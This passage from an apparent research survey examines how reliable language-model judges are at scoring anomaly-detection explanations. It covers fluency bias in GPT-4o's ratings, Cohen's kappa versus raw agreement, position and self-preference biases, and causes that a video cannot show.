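A language model can assess parts of an explanation that have no place on a checklist, such as whether the reasoning makes sense. But it may reward good writing. *O-VAD* (2026), which introduces a system for finding anomalies in industrial videos, compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five experts on the same ten videos. Both rated reports by O-VAD and by a general-purpose model, Qwen3-VL, from 1 to 5:

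| Question | Experts: Qwen3-VL | Experts: O-VAD | GPT-4o: Qwen3-VL | GPT-4o: O-VAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the verdict right? | 2.70 | 4.98 | 2.60 | 4.60 |
| Was the explanation complete? | 3.36 | 4.58 | 4.00 | 3.90 |
| Did the causal reasoning make sense? | 3.02 | 4.30 | 3.70 | 3.60 |

GPT-4o correctly marked many of Qwen3-VL's verdicts as wrong, but still rated its explanations slightly higher than O-VAD's on both of the other questions. It also gave them 4.90 for faithfulness, against 3.90 for O-VAD's. The paper attributes the higher scores to Qwen3-VL's fluent prose. Ten videos are a small sample, and GPT-4o is an old model, but the result suggests that it is risky to ask about an explanation's quality separately from its correctness.

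Text similarity can fail more badly. O-VAD stopped finding any anomalies in videos of sticky rollers when its object tracker was removed. But its similarity score rose from 0.69 to 0.92, because it now produced fluent descriptions of normal behaviour.

#### Annotations and instructions

Judges do much better when they receive the right answer. In the AnomalyJev study, faithfulness scores from the open model Qwen3-VL-30B had a correlation of 0.86 with the first expert's when the model saw the photograph, the outlined defect and its type. Adding a written statement of the verdict and location raised the correlation to 0.95. Removing the photograph then lowered it only to 0.94, so the judge was mostly comparing one text with another.

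Detailed instructions seem to help too. *SecRespond* (2026), a benchmark of responses to computer break-ins, reports a correlation of 0.96 between the scores of language-model judges and those of a security expert who used the same detailed marking scheme. On *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), which tests how models interpret social situations, GPT-5's scores for 100 open-ended answers correlated at 0.76 with the experts' scores. The tasks are too different to attribute this gap to the instructions alone. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a language-model judge on CAVE's justifications, which had no right answer to give the judge, and abandoned it because it agreed poorly with people, especially on plausibility and creativity.

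#### How much a 90% agreement means

Bhagwatkar and colleagues checked GPT-4o's matching of descriptions against human decisions on 50 pairs, and it was right 90% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many pairs really matched. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

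Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If people and the judge each call half the pairs a match, pₑ is 0.5 and 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.8. If each calls a tenth of the pairs a match, pₑ is 0.82 and the same 90% agreement gives a kappa of 0.44. In the second case, a judge that always answered "no match" would also agree with people 90% of the time.

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments of text. On one popular benchmark, judges that agreed with people about 85% of the time had a kappa of only about 0.48. Two judges each gave almost the same verdicts when tests were repeated, but clearly favoured an answer because of its position in the pair. A judge that scores one explanation at a time avoids this bias, but the result shows that repeatable scores can still be wrong. Longer answers had almost no advantage with any of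 the judges. This doesn't contradict the O-VAD result, because a fluent explanation can be short and the study did not include images or video.

Judges may also favour their own writing, which *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) lists as a known problem. This matters for CAVE because GPT-4o was both the judge and the highest-scoring model. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues used Claude 3.5 as the judge instead, GPT-4o's score with the basic prompt rose by 2.5 points, and they concluded that GPT-4o had not favoured itself. But InternVL's score rose by 4.0 points, so GPT-4o's lead shrank slightly. GPT-4o had led by 14.5 points under the original judge, so it still came first under Claude 3.5.

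#### Causes that the camera can't record

Even a better judge could not identify a cause that the video doesn't show. In one of the O-VAD videos, a magnet falls off a board because it has lost its magnetism, but O-VAD reported that the gripper had crushed and dropped it. The magnet looks like an ordinary block of red plastic, so a judge with only the video could not rule that explanation out. The dataset records the real cause, and a judge with that record could mark O-VAD's answer wrong.
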